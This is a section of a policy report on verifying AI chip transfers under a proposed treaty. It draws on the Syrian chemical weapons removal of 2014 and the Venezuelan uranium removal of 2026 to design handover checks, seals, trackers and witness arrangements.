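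Two naval groups escorted the ships that carried chemical materials out of Syria. MarineLink's *Ships Remove More Chemical Materials from Syria* describes one group from Denmark, Norway and Britain under a Danish commodore, and another from Russia and China led by Russia. The British joined only in international waters, according to UN News' *More chemical arms material leaves Syria, joint OPCW-UN mission confirms*. Russia was Assad's ally, while the Western governments wanted him out of power. With both groups at sea, neither side could easily interfere with the cargo unseen, and neither had to put its sailors under the other's command.

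### Waiting for the lorries

The ships were ready long before the cargo was. The first load reached Latakia on 7 January 2014, a week after the deadline for removing all the most dangerous chemicals. The Danish ship *Ark Futura* then went back to sea to wait for more. Officials reported the percentages below at the time.

| Date | What should have left Syria | What had left |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2013 | The most dangerous chemicals | Nothing |
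| 5 February 2014 | The other declared chemicals | Under 5 per cent |
| 27 April 2014 | Everything, under a revised plan | About 92 per cent |
| 23 June 2014 | | The last declared chemicals |

War, bad weather, bureaucracy and technical problems caused the first delay, according to Gulf News' *Syria begins removal of chemical arms material*. In late January the US representative at the OPCW accused Syria of stalling and dismissed its requests for armoured container covers and equipment to detect roadside bombs. Syria replied that rebels had tried to attack the convoys. In February the OPCW-UN Joint Mission encouraged Syria to arrange "systematic, predictable and high-volume movements", according to its *Third shipment of chemical weapons leaves the Syrian port of Lattakia*.

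Both explanations for the delay were plausible. The last 8 per cent of the chemicals sat at a site near Damascus that was hard to reach because of the fighting. But Assad also had reason to keep them, because other governments needed him to stay in power and cooperate as long as he had them. Since Syria controlled the road, nobody else could run a convoy to find out how dangerous it was, and the navies at sea could do nothing to speed things up.

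The last chemicals left 138 days after the February deadline. In that time, 1,000 H100s left running could reach the draft treaty's training limit almost 12 times. A chip treaty could remove this benefit of delay by having technicians unplug the servers and witnesses seal them before the host sets a departure date. The owner could not then use its chips until they arrived, so it would have a reason to press its government to hurry.

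### Chemicals that Syria never declared

On 23 June 2014 the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, announced that the *Ark Futura* had loaded the last of the chemicals "identified for removal" (KGOU's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Ships Last Declared Chemicals Out Of Syria* (2014)). The Local put the total at 1,290 tonnes. Syria had destroyed some of that on site, as the Joint Mission had confirmed in February, so The Local was wrong to report that all of it had left the country.

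The Joint Mission's closing statement says it oversaw the "timely elimination" of Syria's chemical weapons programme. That phrase overstated both the speed and the completeness of the work. Syria later had to amend its declaration many times as inspectors found gaps. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held Assad's government responsible, which the government denied. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, far more than he had declared.

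It is unclear how much of this Syria had hidden in 2014 and how much it made afterwards. Either way, the staff at Latakia could not have caught it, because they were comparing the cargo with Syria's own list. Chip monitors would have one advantage, because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and keep sales records, which the CTB could compare with each state's declaration. But smugglers have already resold many chips, so the records may show only a chip's first buyer.

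### Venezuela's uranium

Venezuela's only nuclear reactor, RV-1, was a small research reactor near Caracas that shut down in 1991. Most of its used fuel went abroad in 1999. The US Department of Energy's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026) lists what remained as 20 British fuel assemblies and a few small American pieces. They held 13.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to just over 20 per cent, well below the usual level for a weapon.

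In April 2026, American and Venezuelan specialists packed the research reactor fuel into a US-supplied cask, less than six weeks after the Americans first visited the site. According to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*, the IAEA kept the fuel under safeguards, its system of accounting and checks, for the whole journey. The cask then travelled about 160 kilometres by road to Puerto Cabello.

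World Nuclear News and Infobae's *El OIEA confirmó el traslado de 13 kilogramos de uranio enriquecido* (2026), which relays the IAEA's account, both report that the Venezuelan army guarded the uranium convoy. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Removes Highly Enriched Uranium from Venezuela* (2026) omits the soldiers and reports that American experts and their partners "escorted the material" to the port. Both accounts are probably true, with the soldiers guarding the convoy and the specialists staying with the cask. Governments would be just as likely to describe a chip shipment in their own favour, so the official record should name who guarded, who watched and who drove.

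The uranium convoy moved at night, as Washington Examiner's *US removes highly enriched uranium from Venezuelan research reactor* reports, and the authorities told the public nothing. But people noticed that several main roads were closed, and rumours spread that nuclear material was being moved (Caraota Digital's *Anuncian traslado de material nuclear desde Caracas* (2026)). Pictures of the convoy soon appeared on social media, according to Runrun.es' *EE.UU. confirma que uranio enriquecido retirado de reactor del IVIC fue trasladado* (2026). Closing roads makes an ambush harder, but it also reveals that something valuable is coming. Chip lorries could travel unmarked in ordinary traffic, since their cargo would not endanger anyone's health in a crash, though robbers could then stop them more easily.

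At the port, the cask went onto the *Pacific Egret*, a ship belonging to Nuclear Transport Solutions, a British state-owned company. Satellite images from 4 May show an escort ship following it towards the United States, according to Fakti's *Why did Venezuela have enriched uranium*, a translation of a BBC investigation. On another voyage, from France to Japan, the *Pacific Egret* carried officers of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, Britain's armed nuclear police (*CNC officers praised after safely escorting MOX shipment to Japan*), which shows that police can guard a cargo aboard a ship run by a separate company.

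Using a British ship also required British approval. Because the carrier was British, the country's nuclear regulator had to assess the security plan, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR security inspectors oversee uranium nuclear fuel transportation* (2026) explains. The British government also agreed to cover up to £10 billion of liability that fell outside both commercial insurance and American law. *‘Provocative’ removal of Venezuela’s uranium by US and UK ‘adds to grievances’* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the minister responsible told Parliament the government was very unlikely to have to pay. Chips would not need a nuclear indemnity, but any foreign carrier might need permission from its own government. For shipments due within 120 days, the treaty's parties should obtain those permissions before the first shipment leaves.

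### Consent three months after an attack

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. His deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. She criticised his detention but cooperated with Washington, and the two countries restored diplomatic relations in March (WTOP News' *Venezuela envió a EE.UU. 13,5 kilos de uranio enriquecido* (2026)). The uranium left Venezuela the following month.

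The two governments gave different accounts of the removal. Venezuela announced it first, on 7 May, and said it had long asked for it. It said the American attack had come within 50 metres of the old reactor and had made the removal urgent (El Financiero's *Venezuela extrae material nuclear ante aumento en nivel de riesgo* (2026)). The next day the US government credited President Trump's leadership, called the removal a sign of "a restored and renewed Venezuela", and claimed to have finished more than two years ahead of schedule.

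There is good evidence that Venezuela wanted the uranium removed. According to the British government, it first asked for this in 2017, when Maduro was in power and on bad terms with Washington. Venezuela no longer had any use for the fuel. The institute's director also reported damage to the site's electricity network in January, which supports the claim that the attack came close. Even Jorge Martin of the Hands Off Venezuela campaign, who called the American operation provocative, told Pashby that the uranium had to be removed.

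Although Venezuela wanted the uranium gone, it may not have freely agreed to how it was removed. With its president in a New York jail, the government could hardly have insisted on a different destination or turned the American specialists away. Under the law of treaties, an agreement obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void. A later Venezuelan government might argue that this agreement is void, though it would gain little, because the Americans plan to reprocess the uranium. But chips that a state had sent abroad under pressure would still work, so its next government might well demand them back.

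The operation was easier for Venezuela to accept because its own army guarded the road and because the request went through the IAEA, which let the government say it had asked an international agency for help. A chip treaty could copy both arrangements. It should also secure each state's consent to shipments when the state joins, since a government that agrees during a crisis may later say it had no choice.

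### Where blame can shift

Only Syria had held the chemicals before they reached Latakia, so it would have had to explain any declared drum missing at the port. A chip shipment might pass from the data centre's staff to a lorry crew, then to a port company, a ship and another lorry crew before it reached its new building. If inspectors counted the chips only at the start and the end, every party that had handled the shipment could deny taking a missing server.

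It helps if the receiver checks the cargo before it leaves, because the receiver then has little basis for claiming later that the wrong cargo arrived. In Venezuela, staff from the company that runs the Savannah River Site, the uranium's destination in South Carolina, helped load the cask, made sure the radiation surveys were complete and checked the acceptance papers. Another team surveyed the cask at the port of Charleston. The comparison with chips is limited, because a few chips are much easier to steal than part of a heavy, radioactive cask.

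More checks at handovers also mean more disputes. If 1 per cent of handovers led to a dispute, 400 shipments with five handovers each would produce 20 disputes, compared with four if each shipment changed hands only once. Dividing the work is therefore worthwhile mainly where the law or politics requires it, such as at a coastline.

### Handing over 1,000 chips

The most thorough check should come before departure. For the reference shipment, technicians would remove the storage drives from the 125 servers and start each server from a disk that both rivals had examined. The witnesses would compare the serial number read electronically from each chip with the treaty's register. At ten minutes a server, one team would need about 21 hours and four teams a little over five. The witnesses would then seal each server in its own crate and seal the crates inside two containers.

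At each later handover, the crews could follow a shorter procedure:

1. The outgoing and incoming crews count the crates together, in front of the witnesses. There should be 125.
2. The witnesses compare every seal with its photograph from departure. They also look for cuts or fresh paint on the containers' walls, floors and hinges, because a thief can leave a seal alone and go in another way.
3. The witnesses choose ten crates at random, start the servers and read the chips' serial numbers. They then fit new seals and photograph them.
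4. Both crew leaders and a witness from each rival sign one record giving the time, the count, the seal numbers and any damage. Responsibility passes to the incoming crew when its leader signs, and the witnesses send copies to both governments and the CTB immediately.
5. If anything is wrong, the outgoing crew stays responsible and the container does not leave. Technicians have 24 hours to read every serial number in it. The party that last signed for a full load has to answer for any missing chips. A crew leader who refuses to sign must name a specific defect within two hours, or the refusal counts as a signature.

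Without the two-hour limit, a crew could hold up a shipment by refusing to sign. The rule on missing chips gives the incoming crew a reason to look carefully, since it would have to answer for a theft it failed to notice. That could be unfair if the previous crew had hidden the theft well, so the incoming crew should not be blamed if a laboratory later finds that a seal it accepted was already forged at the handover. The photographs from each handover would help to establish this.

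If thieves had swapped three of the 125 servers and forged the seals, opening ten crates would catch them only about 22 per cent of the time, so everything would need a full check again at the destination. The procedure also fails if both crews work for the same government, as an army unit and a state-owned port company might, because they could agree to sign for a short load. The record therefore also needs the rivals' signatures.

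### What seals and trackers can replace

Seals save most of the work at a handover, because one team can read ten servers in less than two hours instead of spending most of a day reading all 125. A seal can show that somebody has opened a crate, though it can't stop them. One type used by the IAEA has a loop of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, which leaves a pattern of light that inspectors photograph and compare later. An electronic type sends light through the loop and records the time of each opening, so investigators could tell which crew had the crate.

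Trackers could reduce the number of witnesses needed. The earlier estimate of 60 witnesses on duty for each rival assumed one in each lorry. With electronic seals and a tracker on each lorry, one witness in a car behind might be enough for both, halving the number to 30. But the lorries would have to stay together, and the witness would need to see both whenever they stopped.

A tracker reports its own position, so it is useful only while it stays with the chips. A thief could move it to another lorry, and a government could jam the satellite signal or broadcast a false one. Connecting the tracker to the container's electronic seal would make it harder to remove unnoticed, and a witness on the road can compare the tracker's reports with the road signs. The tracker and seal can bring the police to a robbery only if someone is watching the signal and the police are willing to come.

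Video is a poor substitute for a witness at a handover. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that remote video inspections are easier to fake than in-person visits, for instance with AI-generated footage. A host that controlled the loading bay could also film one set of crates and load another.

Avellar also describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a request and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip must be less than 100 kilometres away. This works for an installed chip, but a chip in a crate has no power and cannot reply, so the method gives only limited visibility during shipping or storage, as Avellar notes.

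The check can still show how long each chip was out of contact, because the server would record the chip's last response before technicians unplugged it and its first response from the new building. If the journey should take three days and installation another two, an inspector would need to visit if the chip still had not responded on the sixth day. But if thieves took the chip on the first day, the inspector would be five days late, so the witnesses and their seals have to cover that period.
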